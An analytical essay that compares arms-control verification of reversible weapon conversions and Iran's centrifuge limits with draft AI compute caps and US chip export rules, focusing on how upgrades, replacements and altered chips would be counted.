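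The United States had already prepared to reverse the conversions. In 2023 a congressional commission called for planning to reopen the tubes and make the B-52s nuclear-capable again, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. Congress then provided $62 million for the submarines, on top of $60 million already in the budget. The Department of War's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* says the spending would allow "a rapid response to expand the number of missiles on alert" if New START expired.

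If the whole $122 million went on the 56 tubes, each would cost about $2.2 million. The true figure is uncertain because the money also covers railcars and other missile-handling equipment, and may not cover every tube. But even several times that amount would be small compared with the cost of new launchers. A new Columbia-class submarine with 16 tubes is usually estimated to cost around $10 billion, or more than $600 million a tube.

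The plan also includes money for engineers to develop and test the procedure for removing the conversion equipment. The Navy had evidently not yet worked out every step, so the first tube would probably take longer than the rest.

Air Force Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could make the whole B-52 fleet nuclear-capable if the president ordered it. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, thought the work would not be very difficult because the wiring was probably still in place. Representative Adam Smith said it would cost "a great deal of money", but neither he nor Gunzinger gave a figure.

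These preparations support Russia's claim that the conversions were reversible, which the United States had not really disputed. They do not show that the United States broke the treaty. Congress barred the Pentagon from committing the $62 million before 1 March 2026, more than three weeks after the treaty expired.

It is less clear whether the Navy has reopened any tubes. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. But in October, Howard (2026), a US Navy officer, wrote in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* that 20 tubes on each submarine remained operational after the conversion. That suggests most or all of the 56 were still closed.

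### The Mk 41 launchers in Romania and Poland

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. It did not ban sea-launched missiles, so an American destroyer could carry Tomahawk cruise missiles with ranges well over 1,000 kilometres, but the US Army could not put them on a truck.

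American destroyers fire Tomahawks from the Mk 41, a block of vertical cells. The crew loads each missile in a sealed canister, and the same cells can hold cruise missiles, anti-submarine rockets or interceptors for missile defence. In 2016 the United States opened a missile-defence site at Deveselu in Romania with Aegis Ashore, a land version of the destroyers' radar, computers and launcher. The site has 24 cells. The United States built a similar site at Redzikowo in Poland, which NATO declared ready in 2024.

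The INF Treaty exempted missiles built and tested solely to intercept objects in the air or in space, so the interceptors were not in dispute. Russia objected to the launcher, arguing that if it could fire Tomahawks from a ship, it could also fire them from land, and that putting it in Romania therefore meant deploying a banned launcher, whichever missiles it held.

In December 2017 the State Department replied that Aegis Ashore lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment needed to launch cruise missiles. It said the land launcher shared some structural parts with the naval Mk 41 but was not the same launcher. It added that U.S. agreements with Romania and Poland described the sites as defensive.

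The treaty also had a type rule. If one launcher was tested with a ground-launched cruise missile, every launcher of that type counted as tested. The Mk 41 had fired many Tomahawks, but the United States held that these were sea-launched missiles and did not trigger the rule.

Russia had no right under the treaty to look inside the Romanian site, because the INF inspections had ended in 2001. The treaty was also failing because the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, an accusation Russia denied. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019.

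### The test of August 2019

Sixteen days later, the Pentagon fired a cruise missile from a Mk 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, off California. The missile flew more than 500 kilometres and hit its target. A Pentagon spokesman confirmed that the launcher was a Mk 41, but said the system was different from Aegis Ashore, which he described as purely defensive.

President Putin said a few days later that the United States could now fire such missiles from Romania and Poland by changing only the software. He doubted that it would tell even its European allies which software was installed. Russia presented the test as proof that its complaint had been right.

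The test proved that a Mk 41 could fire a cruise missile from land, but not how much work the Romanian site would have needed to do the same. Putin may have understated that work, since the American list of missing items included hardware as well as software. But the United States had all of those items on its destroyers, so it would not have had to invent any of them.

If the treaty had still been in force, the launch would have triggered the type rule, and the argument would have been about whether the Romanian launcher was the same type as the one in California. The State Department's statement that the land and sea systems used different launchers would have mattered a great deal, although the department had conceded that they shared some structural parts.

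The Pentagon announced in March 2019, about five months before the test, that it would start making parts for ground-launched missiles. That gap gives a rough idea of how long the work can take, though a test launch is simpler than equipping a working base. The US Army has since fielded Typhon, a trailer-mounted launcher that fires Tomahawks from cells derived from the Mk 41.

### How long, how costly and how visible

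Both disputes depend on how long it would take to restore the missing ability, how much that would cost, and whether the other side would notice.

| Item | What is missing | Cost to restore | What the other side could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated bomber | A wing, the tail or half the fuselage | Probably prohibitive | The pieces, by satellite |
| Trident II tube | Gas generator | About $2.2 million, if the budget covers all 56 | The sealed tube, during an inspection |
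| B-52H | Code switch, connection box and connectors | No agreed figure | The missing parts, during an inspection |
| Aegis Ashore cell | Software, fire-control hardware and support equipment, by the American account | No published figure | Deliveries of missiles and equipment |

The nuclear-capable B-52s may also be distinguishable from outside. TWZ reports that they now have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage. But an owner could add or remove antennas without changing the equipment inside, so the antennas are weaker evidence than an inspection.

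A reversible conversion is dangerous mainly when the owner can undo it faster than the other side can detect the work and respond. If reopening a submarine's missile tubes took six months and inspectors checked them every month, Russia would have at least five months' warning. By this standard, Russia did not need the permanent change it was asking for while inspections continued, although New START allowed only up to 18 a year, spread over many bases. After inspections stopped in 2020, the case for accepting a reversible conversion became much weaker.

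Inspectors would not have had to examine every bomber either. Suppose the United States had secretly restored 10 of the 41 disputed B-52s, and Russian inspectors could choose any five to examine. The chance that all five would still be properly converted is

(31 × 30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (41 × 40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.23

The inspectors would therefore have a 77% chance of finding at least one restored bomber. A small violation would be harder to catch, but it would matter less. Russia's complaint that it could not verify the other 40 bombers thus justified asking for a few more randomly chosen inspections, but not for the United States to exhibit each aircraft.

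This method works poorly for software. Refitting 41 bombers takes time, so an inspection during the work is likely to find some of it. But an owner could prepare new software elsewhere and install it at every site soon after the inspectors left, so the inspectors would know only what each computer contained on the day they visited.

It is also hard to show that a computer cannot do something. An inspector can see that a gas generator is missing, but if a launcher does not fire a cruise missile in a demonstration, its owner may have programmed it not to. Inspectors would have to study the code, and few governments would show a rival the code that runs their missile defences. Inspectors could instead compare a digital fingerprint of the code with one taken earlier, which would reveal any change without revealing the code, but they would still not know what the original code could do. The same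 difficulty applies to radar software, and would apply to features that a manufacturer locks on an AI chip.

Physical changes would be easier to check, but the most obvious one, making the launch cells smaller, would not have worked for Aegis Ashore. New START let a country shorten or narrow a submarine tube until no missile fitted. A Tomahawk with its booster is about 6.25 metres long and the SM-3 interceptor about 6.55 metres, and the two are nearly the same width, so a cell too small for the Tomahawk would also be too small for the interceptor. The United States could instead have let inspectors confirm that the fire-control hardware and support equipment were absent. These take longer to install than software, and someone might see them arrive.

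Both governments later proposed inspections. In October 2020 Putin suggested that Russia could check the Aegis Ashore sites while the Americans and their allies checked for 9M729 missiles in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory on the Baltic. In January 2022, according to a document that the Spanish newspaper El País published, the United States offered to let Russia confirm that the Romanian and Polish sites held no Tomahawks, in exchange for similar access to two Russian missile bases. Such checks would have shown which missiles were in the cells, but not whether the launchers could fire others. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the inspections never took place.

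## Replacement centrifuges under the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators had to write rules for centrifuges, which break down regularly and whose later models do several times the work of the first. A data centre also has thousands of nearly identical machines that fail regularly, with faster models on sale each time one fails. Limits on centrifuges are therefore a closer parallel to a compute cap than limits on battleships or missile silos.

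### Centrifuges and separative work

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most reactors and all uranium bombs depend on. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, crowd towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine does very little, so operators pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas to the next. The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting this takes. If P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their shares of uranium-235, the standard formula is

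SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

For example, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.67% uranium-235, the highest level the JCPOA allowed, takes about 4.7 SWU if the waste still contains 0.3%. Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, does roughly 1 SWU a year, so one machine would need nearly five years to produce that kilogram.

### A number, a model and a layout

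The main limit is in EEAS's *Annex I*, the nuclear annex as published by the European Union's diplomatic service. For ten years from January 2016, Iran was to "keep its enrichment capacity at no more than 5060 IR-1 centrifuge machines". These had to stay in no more than 30 cascades at the main Natanz plant, "in their current configurations". The clause limits the number and model of machines, which together imply a capacity of about 5,060 separative work units (SWU) a year, though it doesn't mention SWU.

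A limit on the number of centrifuges alone would have left a large gap, because Iran already had better machines. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) puts the IR-2m at about 3.7 SWU a year in a full cascade, while Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* gives 4 to 5. For the newer IR-6, the institute expected 6.5 SWU, or 80% of the theoretical figure of 8.1. This was probably optimistic, since Albright and Burkhard's *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development* (2022) found that the IR-6 was achieving only about half its theoretical output, or roughly 4 SWU.

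The table shows what would have happened if Iran had replaced all 5,060 machines one for one. The same calculation works for AI chips. The last column gives the breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The US government estimated this at more than 12 months with the permitted IR-1s and uranium stock. The other times are 12 months divided by the factor by which capacity would have increased. The institute also used this method but warned that it may underestimate the times.

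| Model in all 5,060 places | SWU per machine per year | Total SWU per year | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 1.0 | 5,060 | 12 months |
| IR-2m | 3.7–5 | 18,700–25,300 | 2.4–3.2 months |
| IR-6 | 4–6.5 | 20,200–32,900 | 1.8–3 months |

Iran would have had room to replace its IR-1s with IR-2ms, since the 30 cascades held an average of 169 IR-1s and its full test cascade of IR-2ms held 164. The negotiators ruled out this swap by naming the model. Inspectors could then check each machine's type instead of measuring its performance, as with the type rule for missiles in SALT II.

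Freezing the layout dealt with changes in how cascades were connected. If an operator connects cascades in series, so that the product of one feeds the next, the same machines can enrich uranium to a higher level. Iran had to remove the pipes for such connections from four cascades at Fordow, an underground plant that was to stop enriching uranium. Enforcing the rule at Natanz required a record of the existing layout, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, already knew the plant. The ABM Treaty had no such record for the warning radars it exempted.

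### Spare machines

Iran owned far more IR-1s than it could use under the deal. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* counts more than 18,000 installed in November 2013. Subtracting the 5,060 at Natanz and the 1,044 Iran could keep at Fordow leaves about 12,000, which were stored as spares.

Iran could take a centrifuge out of storage only to replace a failed or damaged one of the same model, and only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. It could not make new IR-1s until the stock in storage fell to 500, and then it could make them only about as fast as the installed ones were breaking.

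Iran used few of its spares. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2019), Iran had withdrawn 52 in about three months. At that rate, it would replace about 200 machines a year, or 4% of the plant, and its spares would last more than 50 years. Without replacements, the plant would have lost about 40% of its machines over the ten years of the limit. Replacing machines with the same model therefore preserved a good deal of capacity but did not add any.

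The spares were also a risk, because they amounted to more than twice the permitted capacity and did not count towards the limit of 5,060. Iran therefore had to dismantle the pipework, valves and power equipment that the surplus machines had used, and store the machines and equipment in one hall at Natanz under continuous monitoring. Its IR-2ms were stored in the same hall. The institute estimated that if Iran reinstalled the IR-2ms during a breakout, the time needed to produce enough uranium for a bomb would fall from 12 months to seven.

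### What the inspectors checked

The IAEA could visit the Natanz buildings every day. Its inspectors checked the number of machines and cascades, their layout, and the contents of the store. Between visits, the agency relied on electronic seals and on instruments that continuously measured enrichment.

The inspectors also monitored the supply of parts. Iran had to give them an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints between tubes, which they could check by counting and numbering each item. They also monitored the equipment that made these parts. This monitoring was meant to last 20 years, twice as long as the limit of 5,060 centrifuges. David Albright, who heads the institute and persistently criticized how the agreement worked in practice, warned in *Update on Iran's Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* (2017) that Iran might be making many other centrifuge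 components outside IAEA monitoring, which would let it expand faster if it left the agreement.

In May 2019 the IAEA reported that the plant still had no more than 5,060 IR-1s in the agreed layout, that the stored machines were still under monitoring, and that Iran had made no new IR-1s as replacements. The rules had by then kept Iran within the deal's central limit for more than three years.

### Running the same machines better

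Iran remained free to run its permitted machines more efficiently. The annex sets no maximum output for an IR-1. The Joint Commission, made up of all the parties, assessed the model at 1.0 SWU a year based on past experience, according to EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016). The institute thought the true figure was between 0.9 and 1.0. If Iran had raised every machine from 0.9 to 1.0 through fewer stoppages or better settings, its capacity would have grown by 11% with the same number of machines. Iran would have found it harder to argue that a heavily redesigned machine was still an IR-1, because the parties also had to agree on a template describing each model.

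Two other limits made such gains less useful to Iran. For 15 years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to that level, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, 5,060 IR-1s can produce that much in about ten weeks. A better-run plant would have reached the limit sooner, but Iran would have had to sell or dilute anything above it. The extra capacity would have mattered mainly if Iran broke the agreement, because it would have shortened the breakout time.

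Iran made a much larger gain from a change in operation in December 2024, long after it had stopped observing these limits. It had been using two cascades of IR-6s at Fordow to enrich uranium from up to 5% to up to 60%. It switched to a 20% feed, and output from the same two cascades rose sharply, to more than 34 kilograms a month, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

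The SWU formula explains most of this. A kilogram of uranium enriched to 60% takes about 17 SWU if the feed is 5% and the waste 2%, but only about 4 if the feed is 20% and the waste 5%. Other centrifuges had already enriched the feed to 20%, so Iran's total capacity had not grown. Counting centrifuges would have shown no change, which is one reason the JCPOA limited the enrichment level and the stockpile as well as the machines.

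### How many advanced machines Iran could test

The JCPOA also let Iran test better models in small numbers at a pilot plant at Natanz. For instance, it could run one IR-4 and a cascade of up to ten more, but only one IR-5. It had to recombine the enriched and depleted gas afterwards, so that the tests left it with no enriched uranium. Iran could study entirely new designs on computers, but needed the Joint Commission's approval to build a prototype.

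The annex allowed up to 30 IR-6 machines from mid-2024, but for the period before that it referred only to single machines and "intermediate cascades". The Washington Institute observed that the public text did not clearly define the earlier cap. The numbers were in a plan that Iran and the other parties had negotiated but not published. The Associated Press obtained a copy, and the Institute for Science and International Security, which had also seen one, published the plan's sections. Iran was to test "roughly 10" IR-6s and later "roughly 20" for about the same length of time.

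By 2017 Iran had run 13 to 15 IR-6s in a cascade, according to Albright. He wrote that most people took the limit of "roughly 10" to mean ten plus or minus one, and that the United States and its European allies had insisted on ten. He also counted eight finished IR-8s, Iran's most advanced model, though Iran was allowed to run only one with uranium. The plan had no rule on whether Iran could keep a stock of them. Many of the machines then broke because their carbon-fibre bellows failed, which brought Iran closer to the limits through what Albright called "accidental compliance".

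Five extra IR-6s would have added very little capacity. At the 6.8 SWU a year per machine that the IR-6 had reached in small cascades, they could do 34 SWU a year, less than 1% of the main plant's output, and Iran could not keep the enriched uranium. They mattered because they helped Iran learn to build and run a better centrifuge. A limit on testing has to be tight to slow that learning, and the word "roughly" made this one hard to enforce.

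In May 2019 the IAEA reported that Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6s but had tested no more than ten of them with uranium, and that "technical discussions" were continuing. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Iran's centrifuge use questioned by UN atomic watchdog* described this as the first time the agency had raised questions about the limits on advanced machines. If the plan's numbers applied only to machines running with uranium, as Iran could argue, it could have installed any number of IR-6s without feeding them uranium. A compute cap would be similarly ambiguous if it did not specify whether chips count once they are installed or only once they are running.

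### The planned switch to measured output

The plan would have changed the counting unit after ten years, in January 2026. Over the following three years, Iran would have replaced its IR-1s with between 2,500 and 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s, depending on the measured output of one machine. The limit would have been 3,500 machines if that output was 3.6 SWU or less and 2,500 if it was 5 SWU or more, falling as output rose between those values. At 3.6 or 5 SWU per machine, the total would have been about 12,500 SWU, roughly two and a half times the old level. Every eight months, the parties would have adjusted the number of machines if their measured performance had changed.

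The institute noticed a gap at the top of the scale. Iran would still be entitled to 2,500 machines if each did 6 SWU, for a total of 15,000 SWU, so it had a reason to make the rotors spin faster. The eight-monthly adjustment might have closed the gap, because it was meant to keep the total SWU equivalent. But the text the institute quotes does not make clear which provision would have prevailed.

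The Joint Commission had agreed in advance how to measure a machine's output. The IAEA would choose a cascade at random, and Iran would feed it natural uranium for nine hours while the flow settled. Iran would then spend three hours collecting everything that came out. Iran and the IAEA would both weigh the product and the waste, and each would analyse half of the samples.

Iran, however, would specify the normal rotor speed, gas flow and temperature, and a lower measured output would allow it more machines. Suppose a model capable of 5 SWU measured only 3.6 because Iran ran it gently. Iran could then install 3,500 and later run them at full output, producing 17,500 SWU, 40% more than the plan intended. The procedure also included measurements with the gas flow 15% above and below normal, which might have exposed an unusually low flow but probably not an unusually low rotor speed.

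### Advanced machines after 2019

The agreement never reached that stage. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments one by one. On 5 September 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced the end of the limits on centrifuge research. Two days later IAEA inspectors found 22 IR-4, one IR-5, 30 IR-6 and three IR-6s centrifuges (the IR-6s is a smaller version of the IR-6) installed or being installed at the pilot plant. By 8 September Iran had altered the pipes on two test lines so that it could collect the enriched uranium. It had also started preparing to reinstall piping for full cascades of 164 IR-4 and 164 IR-2m centrifuges. The special pipework had made cheating easy to see, but it delayed Iran by only a few days once Iran decided to openly stop complying.

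By May 2025 the main Natanz plant contained 36 cascades of IR-1s, 39 of IR-2ms, 23 of IR-4s and three of IR-6s. If each cascade held 174 machines, as the IR-6 cascades at Fordow did, the plant had about 17,600 centrifuges. At 1 SWU for an IR-1, 3.7 for an IR-2m, 3.8 for an IR-4 and 4 for an IR-6, their total capacity was about 49,000 SWU a year. The plant thus had about three and a half times the permitted number of machines and nearly ten times the permitted capacity, though 19 of the 101 cascades were not enriching uranium at the time.

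The IAEA had meanwhile lost track of the spares. Iran stopped implementing the agreement altogether in February 2021 and removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022. By 2025 the IAEA said it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made. Even if Iran had gone back to 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz, inspectors would not have known how many better machines it had elsewhere. After the Israeli and American attacks that began in June 2025, the agency lost access to the enrichment plants too. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives no figure for Iran's current centrifuge inventory.

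The JCPOA is now defunct, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. It reported in November 2026 that inspectors still had no access to Iran's main nuclear sites except the Bushehr power plant.

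## What compute limits and draft treaties say about upgrades

The JCPOA specified a centrifuge model, a layout and a procedure for replacing broken machines. The limits that officials and researchers have written for computing power are less complete. The most developed official limit was a US export rule of January 2025, which gave most countries a quota of AI chips. The government dropped it within months. The most complete draft treaty comes from a research institute, and no government has adopted it. Both the rule and the draft count new, faster chips, but neither clearly covers a chip that its owner makes faster after installing it.

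### How export rules rate a chip

Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty borrows total processing performance (TPP) from the US export rules, give its full formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, so the formula doubles MacTOPS. Some chips also have a feature called "sparsity", which lets them skip zeros in the data and run up to twice as fast. The formula uses the speed without sparsity, so TPP leaves out any speed a program gains from it.

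In October 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, rewrote its definition of a controlled AI chip in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). By the usual account, the old definition covered only chips with fast links to other chips, and Nvidia had responded by making versions with slower links for China. The new definition ignored the links and added performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92.

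The density test stops manufacturers from getting around the limit by making smaller chips. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. If Nvidia divided the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below 4,800. But each would still have a density of 19.4, so the rule would control them all.

Neither measure deals with changes after the sale. As usually quoted, the technical notes to the rule define a chip's speed as the highest figure its manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Every H100 therefore counts as having a TPP of 15,824, even if its owner has found a way to run it faster than advertised. The type rules for missiles and bombers work in a similar way.

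### The country quotas of 2025

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, to regulate the spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. The United States and 18 allies had no country quota, while China, Russia and about 20 others could expect a refusal. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. A government could get up to twice as much by giving the United States certain assurances.

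*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the rule's text. The quota clause describes what it counts in two ways that do not quite match. The quotas "represent permitted cumulative installed base", which suggests the chips in the country, but BIS would add up the TPP of the chips "licensed to each destination cumulatively beginning in 2025". BIS issues a licence before the exporter ships anything, so a chip would count before it arrived. The clause has no procedure for subtracting a chip that later broke or was scrapped. Chips exported before 2025 did not count.

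Suppose a company in one of these countries had imported 1,000 H100s under licences issued in 2025, which used up 15.8 million TPP of the quota. If it replaced them with chips twice as fast, BIS would add 31.6 million TPP to the count, even though the old chips were no longer in use. If the company instead made its H100s run twice as fast, it would have the same capacity as with the new chips, but the count would stay at 15.8 million. The rule therefore overcounted replacements and did not count alterations, which gave owners a reason to speed up old chips rather than replace them.

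The rule gave each company with "National Validated End User" status its own quota in each country where it held that status, separate from the country's share. The quota rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000. For these companies, chips no longer counted toward the quota after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". A company could therefore replace a failed chip with an equally powerful one without using more of its quota, but a faster replacement would use more.

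This was a better measure of what a company had, but it depended on honest reporting. A company could claim that a chip had failed and keep using it, and a chip it had resold would still work for the buyer. The rule required separate permission for most resales, and a report every six months on the number and types of chips in each facility and on any that had been lost or sold. The reports did not have to include measured speeds.

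The companies also needed ways to detect and prevent tampering with their chips, "such as illicit modification". This is the closest the quota rules come to addressing alterations. But the phrase appears in a list of security measures, next to one against the seizure of chips, and probably refers to modification by intruders and smugglers. An owner who improved its own chips could argue that the modification was not illicit.

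Large companies from the United States and its allies could get a "universal" status, which limited the share of their AI computing power in a place rather than the total amount there. They could install no more than 25% outside the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Because the limits were shares, an upgrade in one place changed how much a company could install in another. For example, a company at the 7% limit in Malaysia could install more chips there after replacing its chips in the United States with faster ones.

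An exception for small orders also let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These chips apparently didn't count towards a country's quota, since BIS would count only licensed chips. The allowance reset every January, so a buyer could add the same amount each year.

BIS never enforced the quotas. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025, and promised to publish a notice of rescission and later a replacement rule. The formal removal seems to have been delayed. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked for updates in August 2026 still contained the instructions for applying to ship chips to a country with a quota.

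### A rule for spare parts

An older part of the same regulations deals with upgrades much more directly. It lets exporters send replacement parts abroad without a new licence, but only "on a one-for-one basis". According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a part does not qualify if it improves the accuracy, capability, performance or productivity of the equipment it goes into. BIS's *How to Use License Exception RPL* adds that the parts must be for immediate repair and that exporters may not use the exception to replace equipment "worn out from normal use".

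If one chip in a server of eight H100s failed, the exporter could send another H100. It probably could not send an H200, a later Nvidia chip with the same peak speed but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, because the server would then be more capable. The test applies to the whole machine, so a memory module that made the server faster would also fail.

The American rule is close to the JCPOA rule that Iran could replace a failed centrifuge only with one of the same model. The American rule is stricter about wear, since an exporter can repair a server but cannot replace one that has worn out.

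The Diffusion Rule kept this exception available for AI chips, subject to its usual conditions. Together, the two rules would have given a workable way to separate repairs from upgrades. A like-for-like repair needed no licence, so it probably did not count towards a country's quota, while a better chip generally needed a licence and counted in full. But export rules apply when something crosses a border or changes hands, and an owner who improves the cooling or changes the settings of installed chips may not have to import anything.

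### What counts as an operation

Both draft treaties limit the number of operations in a training run, so they have to define an operation. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, and a co-author drafted a treaty for a global compute cap. It would ban AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulate those that take more than 10^21. It does not cap hardware, so replacing or altering chips would not use up any allowance. States would report the amount and location of advanced hardware held in large concentrations, but the draft does not specify whether to measure the amount in chips or speed, or how often to update the figures.

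That draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training on numbers with fewer bits, and the draft has no rule for converting between formats. Read literally, it would exclude most operations in a modern training run from the count. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, but a developer near the limit could argue for the literal reading.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, close this gap in their draft agreement of November 2025. A run counts as its equivalent in 16-bit operations or as the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so a developer could not reduce the count by switching to shorter numbers. For example, a run of 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers would count as 10^24, although it is equivalent to only half as many 16-bit operations.

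The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Developers could do smaller runs without permission.

### When an upgraded cluster comes under monitoring

The MIRI draft sets no ceiling on the number of chips in monitored facilities. An owner could double the capacity of a monitored data centre without breaking a limit, as long as inspectors could still check what the chips were doing. Upgrades matter more for small clusters, because they can push a cluster over the threshold at which the draft requires monitoring. That threshold is "aggregate effective computing capacity or accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents", which is a TPP of 253,184 or 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

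Because either speed or memory is enough, adding memory can bring a cluster under monitoring even if its speed stays the same. Ten H100s, with 800 gigabytes of memory, fall below the threshold, but ten H200s exceed it because they have 1,410 gigabytes, even though their peak speed is the same. The drafters included memory to prevent owners from spreading a banned training run over many small clusters.

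Faster connections can have the same effect. The draft counts chips in different places as one cluster if the connection between them carries more than 25 gigabits per second. Two offices with ten H100s each could stay outside the monitoring system, but they would become a single cluster of 20 if their owner installed a connection above that speed.

The word "effective" in the definition is misleading, because the draft calculates the figure by adding up each chip's TPP, which is a peak speed, rather than measuring the work the chips really do. An owner who raised utilisation would therefore come no closer to the threshold. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years with 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed, or in five years with 16-bit numbers at 40%, but the chips count as 16 H100-equivalents in both cases.

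The draft also does not specify whether a chip's TPP comes from the manufacturer's brochure or from a test. Suppose a company had 12 H100s and made them 50% faster. By measured speed it would have 18 H100-equivalents and would have to declare them, but by the brochure figure it would still have 12. Counting H100-equivalents instead of chips accounts for such a speedup only if somebody measures it.

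The draft's register of clusters would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, updated at least every 90 days, but it would not supply that measurement. A company below the threshold would not be in the register. The parties to the JCPOA agreed on a procedure for measuring a centrifuge's output, and a compute agreement would need something similar. The MIRI draft leaves many technical details, including a more precise definition of an AI chip, to annexes that negotiators would write later.

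### Broken chips and slowed chips

Under the MIRI draft, owners could not break up a cluster to get below the threshold or move chips between sites to avoid monitoring. A broken, surplus or retired chip would count as a working one until the agreement's technical body certified its destruction. Owners would also need permission to salvage or sell its parts.

The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, stopped counting approved companies' chips as soon as they failed. The MIRI rule is safer, because an owner could otherwise declare chips broken and repair them later. But it would be awkward for small owners. If a company with 16 H100s replaced one that failed, it would have 17 by the draft's count and would have to move them all to a monitored facility or wait for someone to supervise the destruction of the failed chip.

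The technical body could also order owners to slow down their chips by limiting their speed, their memory bandwidth, the number formats they use or the links between them. These limits are meant to let owners run existing AI models, which takes much less communication between chips than training does. But a chip slowed by software can return to full speed without new hardware, a difficulty that also arose with the American launchers in Romania.

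The draft treaty has a stronger answer than the INF Treaty did, because it would keep inspectors in the data centres at all times. If the technical body decided it could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft treats remote monitoring as not yet trustworthy, because current chips probably have security flaws that would let an owner get around it.

### Ageing chips and better designs

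The closest thing to a general rule on upgrades in the MIRI draft is a clause about factories. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could limit the number of AI chips made each year. The limits should "allow replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications" while preventing a country from building up a stockpile that would let it develop dangerous AI more quickly if it left the agreement.

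The clause gives no figure for "modest" and does not specify whether the limit would apply to the number of chips or to their combined speed. The drafters say an AI chip typically lasts only a few years. If the council limited only the number of chips, owners could replace each old chip with a faster one and upgrade most of the world's AI hardware in that time without it counting as expansion.

A separate article would restrict upgrades indirectly by banning research into "more performant or more efficient AI chips" and into better ways of making them. The drafters point out that a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. If the ban worked, replacements could be no better than the best existing design. Total capacity could still rise a good deal as owners replaced their older models with that design, but further replacements would then add nothing.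 The JCPOA slowed Iran's work on better centrifuges for a similar reason.

But the technical body would classify restricted research as either "prohibited" or "controlled", and controlled research could continue under supervision. If it classified chip design as controlled, better chips would keep appearing, and the council would again have to decide whether a faster replacement was an expansion.

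The same article also restricts new software methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities" or "dramatically reduce" the computation that developers need. The drafters consider this essential because, by the estimate they use, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Miotti's draft defines "algorithmic improvement" in its first article, but no later article restricts it.

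It would be hard to decide which improvements are large enough to count. A method that saves 10% of the computation is probably not a dramatic reduction, but ten such methods, one after another, would cut the total to about 35% of the original. Inspectors would catch some of them using the approved list, because they could reject an unfamiliar technique in any run above 10^22 FLOP. Programs that only raise utilisation are a harder case, because they make a run faster without changing its number of operations.

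### When a modified model counts as a new one

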